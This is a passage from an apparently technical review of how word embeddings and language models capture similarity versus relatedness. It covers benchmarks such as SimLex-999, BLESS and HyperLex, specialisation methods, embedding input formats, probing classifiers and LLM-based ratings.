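Both procedures remain valid when the tests depend on each other, as they do in a breakdown because the same synonym pairs enter several comparisons. Dror and colleagues compared word2vec with GloVe on 12 word-similarity sets, which also overlap because they include WordSim-353 and both of its parts. They found a significant difference on 8 sets by counting p-values below 0.05, and on 6 by using a corrected count.

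A correction for multiple tests gets stricter as the number of tests grows, so it helps to choose the important comparisons before looking at the results. A claim about similarity might need only two, comparing synonyms and cohyponyms separately with pairs that are associated but dissimilar. The evaluator can still report the rest of the breakdown as leads to check on new pairs.

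## What breakdowns show about embeddings learned from co-occurrence

Most published breakdowns concern static embeddings, and many date from 2011 to 2016. BERT and similar models have since replaced static embeddings in most applications, and text-embedding models and large language models followed. The scores in this section are therefore of historical interest, but the mechanism behind them still matters because newer models also learn from the contexts in which words appear.

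### How shared contexts bring words together

Word2vec's skip-gram version learns to predict the neighbours of each word in a text. It holds two vectors for every word, a target vector *r* and a context vector *r̂*. The target vector represents the word when the model predicts its neighbours, and the context vector represents it when it is itself a neighbour. As Hill and colleagues set out, the probability of finding context word *c* near target word *w* is

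p(c | w) = exp(r̂_c · r_w) / Σ_v exp(r̂_v · r_w)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. (Telling real neighbours from random words is a cheaper substitute for computing this sum.) Training raises the probability of the neighbours that actually occur, which moves the target vector of *w* towards their context vectors. *Cup* and *mug* both occur near *coffee*, *drink* and *handle*, so their target vectors move towards the same places and end up close together. Evaluators then usually compute cosines between target vectors only.

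Two words can therefore get similar vectors without ever occurring together, as long as they share neighbours. Synonyms share neighbours, but so do cohyponyms (*dog* and *cat* both occur near *feed* and *vet*), antonyms (*hot* and *cold* both occur near *water* and *weather*) and words from the same topic (*sheriff* and *police* both occur near *arrest*). Nothing in the training distinguishes these pairs from synonyms.

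Words that occur together also share neighbours, and the number depends on the window, the stretch of text that counts as a word's context. Suppose *petrol* comes two words after *car* in a sentence. With a window of two words on either side, each word has four context positions, and they share only one of them, the word in between. With a window of ten, each has 20 positions and they share 17. A wide window gives associated words nearly the same contexts, so their cosine should rise. (Word2vec draws a random window size up to the limit for each word, which gives nearer neighbours more weight, but the overlap still grows with the limit.)

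Shared neighbours can also cause errors on individual words. Jana and colleagues found that their detector wrongly classified potato/peel and jacket/zipper as cohyponyms. Their text collection contained few cohyponyms of *peel*, so the nearest words to it were *ginger*, *lemon*, *onion* and *garlic*, which are cohyponyms of *potato*.

### Static embeddings on SimLex-999

In 2015, Hill and colleagues scored several sets of static embeddings on WordSim-353, MEN and SimLex-999. The last column gives rho on the 333 SimLex pairs with the strongest free association.

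| Embeddings | WordSim-353 | MEN | SimLex-999 | 333 most associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' model (2012) | 0.623 | 0.300 | 0.098 | −0.037 |
| Collobert and Weston's model (2008) | 0.494 | 0.575 | 0.268 | 0.07 |
| word2vec | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.414 | 0.26 |
| word2vec with dependency contexts | | | 0.446 | 0.347 |

The three models tested on every benchmark all did worst on SimLex-999, and all four models did even worse on its most associated pairs. On WordSim-353, the Huang model scored nearly as well as word2vec, at 0.623 against 0.655. But it was nearly useless on SimLex-999, and its score on the associated pairs was indistinguishable from zero.

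Hill and colleagues doubt that a bias towards association fully explains the Huang model's results. The model learns from the whole document as well as the nearby words, which should pull together words from the same topic. That should help it on MEN, which rewards relatedness, but it scored only 0.300 there. It may simply be a weaker model that did well on WordSim-353 but not on other lists.

Only the full list contains the 99 random pairs, which may account for part of the drop between the last two columns. If a model correctly puts a share *p* of the pairs at the bottom and orders the rest at random, its rho averages about 3p(1 − p). With 99 pairs out of 999 that is 0.27, but the real figure must be lower because some associated pairs are rated as low as random pairs.

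### Narrower windows and grammatical contexts

If wide windows favour association, a narrow window should produce vectors that lean more towards similarity. Using grammatical contexts is another way to get this effect. A parser identifies the grammatical links in each sentence, known as dependencies, and the model learns from linked words instead of nearby ones. In "the sheriff arrested the burglar", *sheriff* has the context "subject of *arrested*" and *burglar* has the context "object of *arrested*", so the two words don't share a context even though they are only three words apart. *Sheriff* shares its context with words like *detective* and *constable*, which can also be the subject of *arrested*.

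Levy and Goldberg found that vectors trained on dependency contexts are less topical than ordinary word2vec vectors and reflect more of what they call functional similarity. For example, ordinary vectors place Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, near its headmaster, Dumbledore, while dependency-based vectors place it near Sunnydale, the setting of another fantasy series.

The SimLex-999 scores are consistent with this. Dependency contexts raised rho by only 0.03 on the full list but by almost 0.09 on the 333 most associated pairs, where distinguishing similarity from association helps a model most. The 95% intervals for those pairs overlap (0.16 to 0.36 for word2vec and 0.25 to 0.44 for the dependency version), so the difference is only suggestive. The gain was largest for verbs (rho rose from 0.27 to 0.38), slightly smaller for nouns (0.38 to 0.47) and negligible for adjectives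 (0.48 to 0.50). Hill and colleagues connect the larger gain for verbs with the idea that a verb's meaning depends on the things that take part in the action.

The evidence on window size is less consistent. When Hill and colleagues cut word2vec's window from ten words to two, its score hardly improved. With static vectors made by compressing a table of co-occurrence counts, the wider window did slightly better, and its advantage was clearer on the most associated pairs, which is the opposite of what the overlap argument predicts.

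Hershcovich, Toledo and colleagues (2019), in *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models*, tested every window size from 1 to 15 on nine benchmarks. They trained static embeddings on Wikipedia with skip-gram and with CBOW, which reverses skip-gram by predicting a word from its neighbours. The table shows the relative change in rho on five of the benchmarks as the window grew from 2 to 15.

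| Benchmark | CBOW | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, relatedness part | +42% | +4% |
| WordSim-353, similarity part | +13% | −6% |
| MEN | +9% | −2% |
| SimVerb-3500 | +6% | −30% |
| SimLex-999 | −1% | −20% |

The two algorithms respond very differently to window size, so no single size is best for similarity. But the benchmarks fall in much the same order in both columns, as the overlap argument predicts. Wider windows help most, or hurt least, on the relatedness part of WordSim-353, and they help least, or hurt most, on SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, the two sets rated strictly for similarity.

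Hershcovich and colleagues suspected that part of speech was involved. As the window grew from 1 to 15, the share of an adjective's nearest neighbours that were also adjectives fell from 66% to 39% in skip-gram, with smaller falls for nouns and verbs. A narrow window captures a word's immediate grammatical surroundings, so the word's nearest neighbours tend to be words that could replace it. But SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 contain only pairs with matching parts of speech, so a model gains nothing on them by keeping nouns apart from verbs. The researchers do not resolve this contradiction. One possible explanation is that vectors from narrow windows also separate words more finely within a part of speech.

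Vectors learned from dependency contexts don't always reflect similarity, either. In *Comparative Probing of Lexical Semantics Theories for Cognitive Plausibility and Technological Usefulness*, Branco, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) used word vectors to predict brain scans of nine people looking at 60 nouns with pictures. Dependency-based vectors were the most accurate at 82.8%, followed by vectors made from people's free associations at 81.2%. Word2vec reached 77.8%, and the best vectors made from WordNet's hierarchy reached 72.8%. Branco and colleagues suggest that dependencies and free associations both reflect which things take part in the same typical situations, which is closer to association than to similarity. BERT, the one newer model tested, scored 78.0%, no better than the static GloVe vectors at 78.6%.

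### Which relations come closest in BLESS

BLESS shows more directly what lies near a word. Baroni and Lenci built static embeddings from co-occurrence counts in about 2.7 billion words of text, an older approach than word2vec, which appeared two years later. Three of their models differ mainly in how much text counts as context. The table lists the relations for each model from nearest to farthest by standardised cosine.

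| Context | Nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Two content words on either side | Cohyponyms; events and hypernyms; parts; attributes; random words |
| Twenty content words on either side | Cohyponyms; events; hypernyms, parts and attributes, with no significant difference; random words |
| The whole document | Cohyponyms, by a much smaller margin; the other relations; random words |

All three models separate related words from random ones and place cohyponyms closest, but they differ in how well they separate the relations from each other. The narrow-window model orders the relations most clearly. The document model distinguishes them less sharply, since two words can appear in the same document for many reasons. A benchmark that mainly contrasts related pairs with random pairs would hardly distinguish the three models.

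Verbs for events rank surprisingly high in similarity to related nouns. *Bark* and *dog* have very different meanings, but they often appear next to each other, so even a narrow context window gives them some of the same neighbours.

The position of hypernyms also conflicts with human similarity ratings, since SimLex-999 raters scored direct hypernyms above cohyponyms, while these vectors place cohyponyms closer. BLESS has more cohyponyms than hypernyms per noun, which may add to the cohyponyms' lead, but a distributional explanation is also plausible because *owl* and *crow* occur in similar sentences, while *animal* occurs in sentences about every kind of creature. In the word network that Jana and colleagues used, *owl* shares more contexts with *crow* and *vulture* than with *animal*, and *creature* is not among the 200 words nearest to *owl*.

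The preference for cohyponyms is strong enough that cosine can be used to detect them. Jana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on 5,835 noun pairs from BLESS, half of them cohyponyms and half a mixture of hypernyms, parts and random words. Labeling a pair as cohyponyms whenever its cosine exceeded a threshold was right 79% of the time, while the best classifier trained on the individual vector entries was right 62% of the time. Since the pairs come from BLESS, this doesn't independently confirm Baroni and Lenci's result. The threshold would also do less well on a set with synonyms or antonyms, which BLESS leaves out.

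A later study by Brown, Yee and colleagues, *Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range*, compared eight static models with 19 sets of human ratings covering a wider range of relations. Some sets measured overall similarity, and others measured a specific link, such as how typical a place is for a person (airport/pilot) or an object for an action (strum/guitar). The models did best on similarity. Word2vec's two algorithms scored highest there, but GloVe scored highest on the links between actions and their participants and between parts of an event, so which model looks better depends on the kind of rating used.

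Brown and colleagues found that static models do best on similarity, whereas Hill and colleagues found that they capture association better, but the two studies use different comparisons. Pairs in WordSim-353 and MEN can score highly for any kind of link, which suits vectors that bring together words with any kind of shared context. Brown and colleagues asked about one specific link at a time, and a cosine can't show which link it reflects. Static embeddings can therefore be good at detecting that two words are connected, fair at judging similarity and poor at identifying a particular thematic relation.

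Brown and colleagues left out BERT and its successors, partly because psychologists still widely use static models to study isolated words. They were also unsure whether models designed for words in sentences would do better on word pairs without context.

### Category membership in HyperLex

A more basic problem is that cosine can't show which word in a pair is the hypernym, because it is symmetric. It gives dog/animal and animal/dog the same score, although a dog is a type of animal and not the reverse. For *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked native English speakers "To what degree is X a type of Y?" for 2,616 word pairs, with at least ten raters for each. Agreement was very high, with an average correlation of 0.854 between two raters. When the set included a pair in both directions, people rated the correct direction higher 94% of the time.

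People give quite different ratings when asked to what degree one thing is a type of another than when asked how similar the two are. *Mouse* and *rat* get 7.78 in SimLex-999 but 2.22 in HyperLex, because a mouse is similar to a rat but not a type of rat. The table gives rho on both sets for several static embeddings.

| Method | HyperLex | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.167 | 0.415 |
| Paragram | 0.243 | 0.685 |
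| Paragram+CF | 0.320 | 0.742 |
| Comparison of word frequencies | 0.279 | |
| Agreement between two people | 0.854 | 0.673 |

The frequency method scores a pair higher when the category word is much more common than the other word, as *animal* is than *owl*. It uses almost no information about meaning, yet it beat word2vec and Paragram. Vulić and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 111 pairs that appear in both sets, and the embeddings still matched the similarity ratings much better than the HyperLex ratings, so the different pairs in HyperLex don't fully explain the embeddings' low scores.

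Symmetry can't be the only cause. Vulić and colleagues also tried two static methods designed to represent categories and members asymmetrically. One represents each word as a region of space instead of a point, so that a category can contain its members, and the other orders words from general to specific. Their best variants scored 0.206 and 0.191, little better than word2vec. Vulić and colleagues point out that the ordering model was limited because it learned only whether one word is a type of another, not to what degree. The cohyponym problem seen in BLESS probably also contributes, since vectors that place *mouse* nearest to *rat* will give a high score to a pair that people rate low.

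The overall score also doesn't show how much results differ between parts of speech. Paragram+CF reached 0.629 on verb pairs but only 0.267 on the 2,163 noun pairs. This may be because "type of" and "similar to" are harder to separate for verbs such as *talk* and *communicate* than for nouns such as *mouse* and *rat*.

### Pushing vectors towards one notion

Since text alone mixes the relations, researchers have tried adding information from dictionaries or psychological data, which is called specialisation. In *Specializing Word Embeddings for Similarity or Relatedness*, Kiela, Hill and Clark (2015) trained skip-gram vectors on 8 billion words and added either a thesaurus with synonyms for almost 80,000 words, for similarity, or the University of South Florida free-association norms, for relatedness.

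They added the resource through either joint training or retrofitting. In joint training, for each word in the text, the model also learns to predict that word's synonyms or associates, either one chosen at random or all of them. In retrofitting, the model first learns from text as usual, then trains on the resource as if it were a second text. The last two columns show accuracy on 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and on sorting news articles by topic.

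| Training | SimLex-999 | MEN | Synonym questions | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.31 | 0.68 | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Text, then thesaurus (retrofitting) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 88.8% | 84.6% |
| Text with all synonyms (joint) | 0.44 | 0.60 | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Text with one random associate (joint) | 0.43 | 0.72 | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Text with all associates (joint) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 66.3% | 84.8% |
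| Thesaurus only | 0.26 | 0.14 | | |

The thesaurus raised SimLex-999 scores, and retrofitting did so without lowering the score on MEN, so embeddings can get better at similarity without getting worse at relatedness. The clearest practical result is on the synonym questions, where retrofitting with the thesaurus gave nine more correct answers than text alone and joint training on all associates gave nine fewer. The news results suggest that association helps more with topics, as one would expect, but the differences are under one percentage point, and the vectors retrofitted with the thesaurus also beat text alone.

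The associations, however, raised the SimLex-999 score from 0.31 to as much as 0.43, nearly as far as joint training with synonyms did. This is surprising because SimLex-999 penalises models for confusing association with similarity. One reason may be that people's free associations include many similar words, such as *wolf* in response to *fox*. Another is that all the pairs in SimLex-999 except the random ones came from these same norms. A model that learned which pairs are in the norms could rank the random pairs last, which by itself can give a score of up to 0.27. Vectors trained only on the norms scored just 0.08 after one pass, so the model can't have memorised much in that time. Even so, because of the overlap, the gain isn't clean evidence that the vectors capture similarity better.

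Counter-fitting adjusts existing static vectors to satisfy constraints from dictionaries, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. This directly addresses the pairs that vectors learned from shared contexts represent worst. Applying it to Paragram (Paragram+CF) raised rho on SimLex-999 from 0.685 to 0.742, nearly as high as the 0.78 that a typical rater reaches against the average of the others. It added 0.077 on HyperLex, which Vulić and colleagues suggest is due to its handling of antonyms.

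### Do the gains reach words outside the resource?

Retrofitting changes only the vectors of words that the thesaurus lists, so a rare technical term or a new word gets no benefit unless another method extends the changes to it. SimLex-999 is poorly suited to detecting this problem, because its words are common enough to have free-association data, and a thesaurus of 80,000 words probably covers nearly all of them. The thesaurus also likely lists some of the benchmark's most similar pairs, such as student and pupil, as synonyms. The benchmark then partly measures whether the thesaurus and the raters agree about which words are synonyms, and they mostly will.

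Too many passes over a thesaurus can lower a model's score. When Kiela and colleagues trained their model on the thesaurus repeatedly, its SimLex-999 score rose to 0.53 after five passes and then declined, which they attribute to overfitting. On MEN, repeated passes over the norms gave a best score of 0.74, only slightly above the score from joint training.

Some evidence suggests that gains extend to new pairs of familiar words. For example, Paragram+CF far outperforms word2vec on SimVerb-3500, and most of those pairs are not in SimLex-999. This result shows that specialised vectors can order pairs they weren't tuned on, but it provides little evidence about words that the resource lacks, because most of the verbs are in dictionaries too.

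HyperLex includes a split that suits this question better, in which no word in the training pairs appears in the test pairs. Vulić and colleagues made this split because a program trained on dog/animal, cow/animal and cat/animal may learn only that *animal* is usually a category, and score any pair containing it highly. To test a specialised model in the same way, an evaluator can remove a random sample of words from the thesaurus before specialisation, then score pairs made of those words separately. If the gain disappears on those pairs, the method has mostly copied the thesaurus into the vectors.

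## What breakdowns show about current language models

With static embeddings, the obvious score for a word pair is the cosine of the two stored vectors. With current models, an evaluator can compute the cosine of a text-embedding model's vectors for the two words, compare vectors taken from inside a language model, or ask a language model to rate the pair. The choice can greatly change the result. For example, antonyms and synonyms have similar cosines in recent models, yet antonymy is the easiest relation for other methods to detect.

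### Cosines from text-embedding models

Text-embedding models probably learn mostly from sentences, so a single word is an unusual input, although the companies that sell the models do not publish their training procedures. *One Word Is Not Enough* measures how much the input format matters, using seven models and eight formats. Four of the formats are the bare word with or without a space before or after it. The other four put the word in a short phrase: "the word dog", "word: dog", "meaning: dog" and "Represent the semantic concept: dog". The table gives rho for the bare word and for each model's best format.

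| Model | SimLex-999, bare | SimLex-999, best | MEN, bare | MEN, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed-english-v3.0 (Cohere) | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.749 | 0.759 |
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 0.502 | 0.671 | 0.739 | 0.836 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.566 | 0.654 | 0.784 | 0.855 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568 | 0.650 | 0.738 | 0.819 |
| voyage-3 (Voyage AI) | −0.071 | 0.587 | 0.096 | 0.826 |
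| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536 | 0.576 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.286 | 0.567 | 0.439 | 0.708 |

The input format can matter as much as the choice of model. On SimLex-999, text-embedding-3-small comes fifth with bare words and second with the best formats. On MEN, voyage-3 does about as well as the other models when each word comes in a phrase, but someone who tested it only on bare words would conclude that it has learned nothing about word meaning.

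Adding a space before the word lowers text-embedding-3-large's score on WordSim-353 from 0.723 to 0.551. The likely cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model reads. Some tokenizers treat a leading space as part of the word, so the model gets a different unit. Others strip the space, and models that use them score the same with or without it.

The study chose each model's best format by its score on the same benchmark it used to report the result. This inflates the result, because the highest of eight scores is partly luck. According to the full results, if an evaluator instead chooses the format by MEN score and tests it on SimLex-999, five of the seven models keep the same format and embed-english-v3.0 loses only 0.003, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B drops from 0.567 to 0.474. Most of the gains are therefore real, but evaluators should still choose the format on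 one set of pairs and report the score on another.

The study also suggests that the phrases help models distinguish synonyms from words that merely go together, because the gains are largest on SimLex-999. It has no breakdown by relation, so this is untested, and the overall scores give it little support. If a phrase moved a model away from association, the model should gain on SimLex-999 and gain little, or lose, on MEN. But five of the seven models gain about as much on MEN as on SimLex-999, or more, which looks like a general improvement.

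The exception is embed-english-v3.0. With "Represent the semantic concept", its score rises by 0.092 on SimLex-999 and falls by 0.066 on WordSim-353 and 0.020 on MEN. These changes are consistent with a shift towards similarity, which could be tested by comparing synonym pairs directly with associated but dissimilar pairs, as in step 3 of the breakdown.

The best SimLex-999 score in the table, 0.692, is still below the 0.742 that counter-fitted static vectors reached in 2016 using dictionaries, and below the 0.78 of a typical human rater.

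### The same pairs rated for similarity and relatedness

SimLex-999 and MEN contain different pairs, so a gap between a model's scores on them could come from the pairs as well as from the question the raters answered. TxThmNorms, which Landrigan and Mirman published in 2016, avoids this problem because it has human ratings of both taxonomic similarity and thematic relatedness for the same 659 pairs. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* gives rho against each set of ratings:

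| Score | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, text-embedding-3-large | 0.347 | 0.182 |
| Cosine, BERT | 0.229 | 0.239 |
| WordNet closeness | 0.620 | −0.374 |
| Neural network with two outputs | 0.667 | 0.506 |

OpenAI's model scores higher on similarity than on relatedness. With 659 pairs, the 95% interval is 0.28 to 0.41 for similarity and 0.11 to 0.25 for relatedness, so the difference is probably real. BERT shows no visible difference between the two. Both models score far below WordNet on similarity. WordNet's negative score for relatedness means that pairs close together in its hierarchy tend to have low thematic ratings in this set.

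The embeddings' scores are probably lower than they could be, because the researchers computed these cosines from single words. When they built their own network, they put each word in a short phrase.

A cosine also has a built-in handicap here, because it is one number per pair and the raters gave two. If two sets of ratings correlate at *r*, no single score can correlate with both of them at more than

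√((1 + r) / 2)

At r = −0.4, for instance, the limit is 0.55. The formula is for ordinary correlations. The network in the last row avoids the limit by producing two numbers. Its inputs are the text-embedding-3-large vectors of both words and some WordNet features, and it learned from 71,346 pairs rated by language models. Its higher scores suggest that the vectors contain information about both notions that a cosine can't separate, though the WordNet features must account for some of the gain.

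TxThmNorms and SimLex-999 treat similarity somewhat differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, breakfast and dinner get 0.941 for similarity in TxThmNorms and 0.149 in SimLex-999. They belong to the same category, which earns a high rating in TxThmNorms, but they are far from synonymous. Relatedness ratings also differ between benchmarks, with camel and desert getting 0.903 in TxThmNorms and 0.580 in MEN. A model that gives cohyponyms high cosines will therefore look better on TxThmNorms similarity than on SimLex-999, and an evaluator who pools the two will be training or testing on contradictory ratings.

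### Vectors from inside a language model

In a language model such as BERT, a word's vector varies with the layer of the network as well as with the sentence, so the evaluator has to choose some of these vectors and combine them. Li, Bouraoui and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings*, compared several ways of doing this with the large version of BERT and up to 500 Wikipedia sentences per word:

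| Source of the word's vector | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer, before any context | 0.509 | 0.729 |
| Last layer, averaged over sentences | 0.587 | 0.709 |
| All 24 layers, averaged over sentences | 0.578 | 0.826 |
| Last layer, with the word itself hidden | 0.410 | 0.609 |
| GloVe, for comparison | 0.437 | 0.782 |

The same model can score clearly above GloVe on SimLex-999 or slightly below it, depending on how the evaluator extracts the vectors. For the fourth row, the researchers replaced the word with a blank in each sentence, so the vectors reflect only the surrounding context. These vectors did worst on word similarity but were much better at capturing what kind of thing a noun names. When the researchers used the vectors to sort nouns into WordNet's 25 broadest categories, hiding the word raised mean average precision from 45.6% to 66.5%.

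*Rethinking Word Similarity* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of only 0.39 for BERT on SimLex-999. Zhou and Gao's team averaged the last four layers of the smaller version of BERT, while Li's team tested only nouns. The two results therefore don't conflict, but they show that BERT has no single score on SimLex-999.

Zhou, Gao and their co-authors also replaced the cosine. They trained a classifier to predict a word from its vector in a sentence, and defined the similarity of *berry* and *seed* as the probability the classifier assigns to *seed* when given a vector for *berry*. This raised rho from 0.39 to 0.44 on SimLex-999, from 0.54 to 0.67 on WordSim-353 and from 0.59 to 0.66 on MEN. Some of the apparent weakness of the vectors therefore comes from the cosine. The gain is smallest on SimLex-999, so there is no sign that the method favours similarity over association.

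Models built to generate text have the same difficulty with single words as text-embedding models. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* compares cosine similarities for BATS pairs linked by word form, BATS pairs linked by meaning, and random pairs from WordNet. The researchers fed each model one word at a time and used the output of its final layer. Word2vec, GloVe, the sentence-embedding model SBERT and Google's PaLM embeddings separated related pairs from random ones best. Apple's OpenELM and OpenAI's older embedding model ADA-002 barely separated them, and most of the other models separated the pairs linked by meaning from random ones poorly.

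This comparison pools synonyms, antonyms, categories and parts, so it can't show which relations cause the poor separation of cosines. Poor separation also doesn't prove that the vectors are poor. ADA-002 and OpenELM had equally unimpressive plots of cosines, but they were the best and worst models on the BATS analogies, where the researchers added and subtracted vectors to find the missing word. ADA-002 got 41% right, against 35% for GloVe and under 2% for OpenELM. An analogy only requires the right word to be nearer than every other word, so a model can score well even if all its cosines are high.

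Giving the model a task helps a great deal. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used LLaMA3-70B, an open model from 2024, as a reverse dictionary. They showed it descriptions, each followed by the word it describes, and then a new description without its word. They represented the missing word by the vector that the model formed for the new description, from which it would predict that word.

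With 72 examples in the prompt, these vectors reached 0.776 on SimLex-999, about the same as a typical rater, while the static FastText embeddings reached 0.464. With 48 examples, they reached 0.771 on SimLex-999 and 0.755 on MTurk-771, whose word pairs are rated for relatedness.

The method of comparing vectors also affected the scores here. Ranking the entries of each vector and correlating the two rankings gave 0.771 and 0.755, while cosine gave 0.705 and 0.668 for the same vectors. This may be because a few very large entries in a language model's vectors dominate the cosine, while in a ranking they count no more than other entries.

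These scores aren't directly comparable with those for bare words, because the model worked from a description. A description specifies which sense of the word is meant and often names its category, which is much of what SimLex-999 tests. Xu's team also report only overall correlations for the word pairs, so it is unclear how well the vectors separate synonyms from antonyms or from associated words.

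They did find one systematic weakness in a different test, in which people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The vectors predicted 52% of the choices, compared with 43% for FastText and 33% for guessing. People agreed with each other about 68% of the time. Errors were most common where people had relied on colour or texture, which a model trained on text can learn about only from descriptions.

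### Synonyms, antonyms and other relations

Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared synonym and antonym pairs using word2vec, GloVe, BERT and OpenAI's two text-embedding-3 models. In the models whose cosines Luisto plots, synonyms and antonyms have much the same cosine distribution. Cosine similarity thus does little to separate synonyms from antonyms in newer models, as in static embeddings.

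The vectors nevertheless contain the distinction. Luisto trained a small neural network on the difference between the two words' vectors, with no word shared between the training and test pairs. The network classified 85% of the test pairs correctly with text-embedding-3-large and 65% with word2vec. When words could appear in both sets, accuracy with text-embedding-3-large rose to 91%, so some of that accuracy came from memorising words.

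Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, did no better than guessing, probably for reasons that have little to do with the vectors. The order of the words in a synonym or antonym pair is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses the sign of the difference between their vectors, so a classifier that draws a single straight boundary has no consistent pattern to learn.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* breaks results down by more relations. The researchers took 1,000 WordNet pairs for each relation and 1,000 random pairs, and put them into sentences such as "A and B are connected". They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict which of the five kinds each pair belonged to. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer.

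| Kind of pair | Pythia (70 million parameters) | GPT-2 (124 million) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms (happy, sad) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Random (dog, table) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Category, then member (dog, beagle) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Member, then category (dog, animal) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

By contrast, average cosines were nearly identical across relations in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, except for a slight difference in Llama's last layer. In all three models, the classifier found antonyms the easiest relation to identify and synonyms the hardest. Spelling may explain part of this, because many antonyms in WordNet differ only by a prefix such as *un-*, which is easy to detect without knowing what the words mean.

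The classifier detects direction less reliably than the table suggests. When the researchers reversed category-then-member pairs, accuracy on those pairs in Llama 3.1 dropped from 0.89 to 0.65, while accuracy on random pairs stayed at 0.91. The classifier may therefore have learned partly which words tend to appear in which kind of pair. Accuracy also depends on format. Averaged over layers and relations, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.47 with a sentence that the classifier had not seen in training, and to 0.55 with the two words alone.

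Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, found almost the opposite ranking. They trained classifiers on more than 6.8 million combinations of a word, a relation and a related word, and found that asymmetric relations, such as those between category and member or whole and part, were more distinct than the symmetric relations, synonymy and antonymy.

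The difference may come from how the vectors were made. In the Llama experiment, both words were in one sentence and the researchers averaged over all of it, so the model had already processed the words together. Cao's team used a formula that combines a separate vector for each word, intending it to cover words from different sentences. A language model may well be able to recognise two words as opposites when it processes them together without encoding the opposition in separate vectors, which cosine similarity always relies on.

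Garcia's earlier experiment, described by Cao and her co-authors, illustrates how hard it is to identify synonyms by comparing separate vectors. Garcia took sentences like "we're going to the airport by coach" and replaced the last word with a synonym (*bus*) or with a different means of transport (*bicycle*). BERT's vector for the original word was closer to the synonym's than to the other word's in fewer than half of the cases. The identical surrounding sentence seems to have influenced the vectors more than the word did. Static embeddings, which ignore the sentence, were right more than half of the time.

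Tests built from WordNet leave out association. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) includes it in a test for small language models. Each target word has three candidates: a word from the same category, a thematically linked word from another category, and an unrelated word. The main measure is how often the same-category word has a higher cosine with the target than the thematic word does, where guessing gives 50%. A model that captures only association should fail this test, but not a comparison with random words.

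### Relations as matrices

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues used their enlarged version of BATS to test whether a relation corresponds to a fixed linear operation on word vectors. For each relation, they looked for two matrices, one to multiply the first word's vector and one to multiply the second's, so that the two products add up to zero when the words are related and to a vector of length at least 1 when they are not. The error is the average squared length of this sum for related pairs, so 0 is a perfect fit.

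| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms (student, students) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts about the world (fox, den) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Word meaning, all ten | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Binary antonyms (up, down) | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Part and whole (car, engine) | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

RoBERTa is a 2019 model closely related to BERT, and ModernBERT is more recent. The researchers interpret the table as evidence that models represent word forms linearly and word meanings less so. They also note that relations are harder to fit when one word has many partners.

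However, the errors probably reflect the lists of pairs more than the models. The word-form lists contain only 100 to 200 pairs, while a pair of GloVe vectors has 600 entries. With so few pairs, suitable matrices exist for almost any vectors, including random ones, so an error of 0 is uninformative.

Lists in which words recur have the reverse problem. Suppose that car/engine, boat/engine and boat/mast are on the part-whole list and car/mast is not. If we join the two word vectors in each pair into one long vector, car/mast equals car/engine minus boat/engine plus boat/mast. Matrices that give zero for the three related pairs must therefore also give zero for car/mast, although the result should have a length of at least 1. This happens with any embedding, which would explain why three such different models make almost the same errors.

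### Asking a model for ratings

A language model can also rate a word pair directly, on any number of scales. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* tested this on TxThmNorms before using DeepSeek-V4, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-Turbo to rate its 71,346 training pairs. The prompt defined similarity and relatedness and gave examples for points on each scale. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with the human ratings.

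| Prompt | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Scores first, then reasons | 0.818 |
| Definitions only, without scales and examples | 0.839 |
| Reasons first, then scores | 0.854 |

All three are far above the 0.347 and 0.182 that text-embedding-3-large reached with cosine similarity on the same pairs. The embedding figures are Spearman correlations, but the gap is much too large for that to matter. Asking for reasons first also roughly halved the leakage between the two scales, so relatedness affected the model's similarity scores less, and vice versa.

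The small differences between prompts are less reliable, since the researchers chose the best prompt on the same 659 pairs. They then trained their neural network on ratings made with that prompt and used TxThmNorms as an external test, so its scores of 0.667 and 0.506 may be slightly inflated.

A model that rates word similarity well may not be able to name the relation between two words. In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, language models read two dictionary definitions and had to identify the relation in both directions. The table shows the average results across models when the prompt contained no examples.

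| Relation | Right in both directions | Right in one | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| Hypernymy | 22% | 39% | 40% |
| Whole and part | 3% | 18% | 79% |

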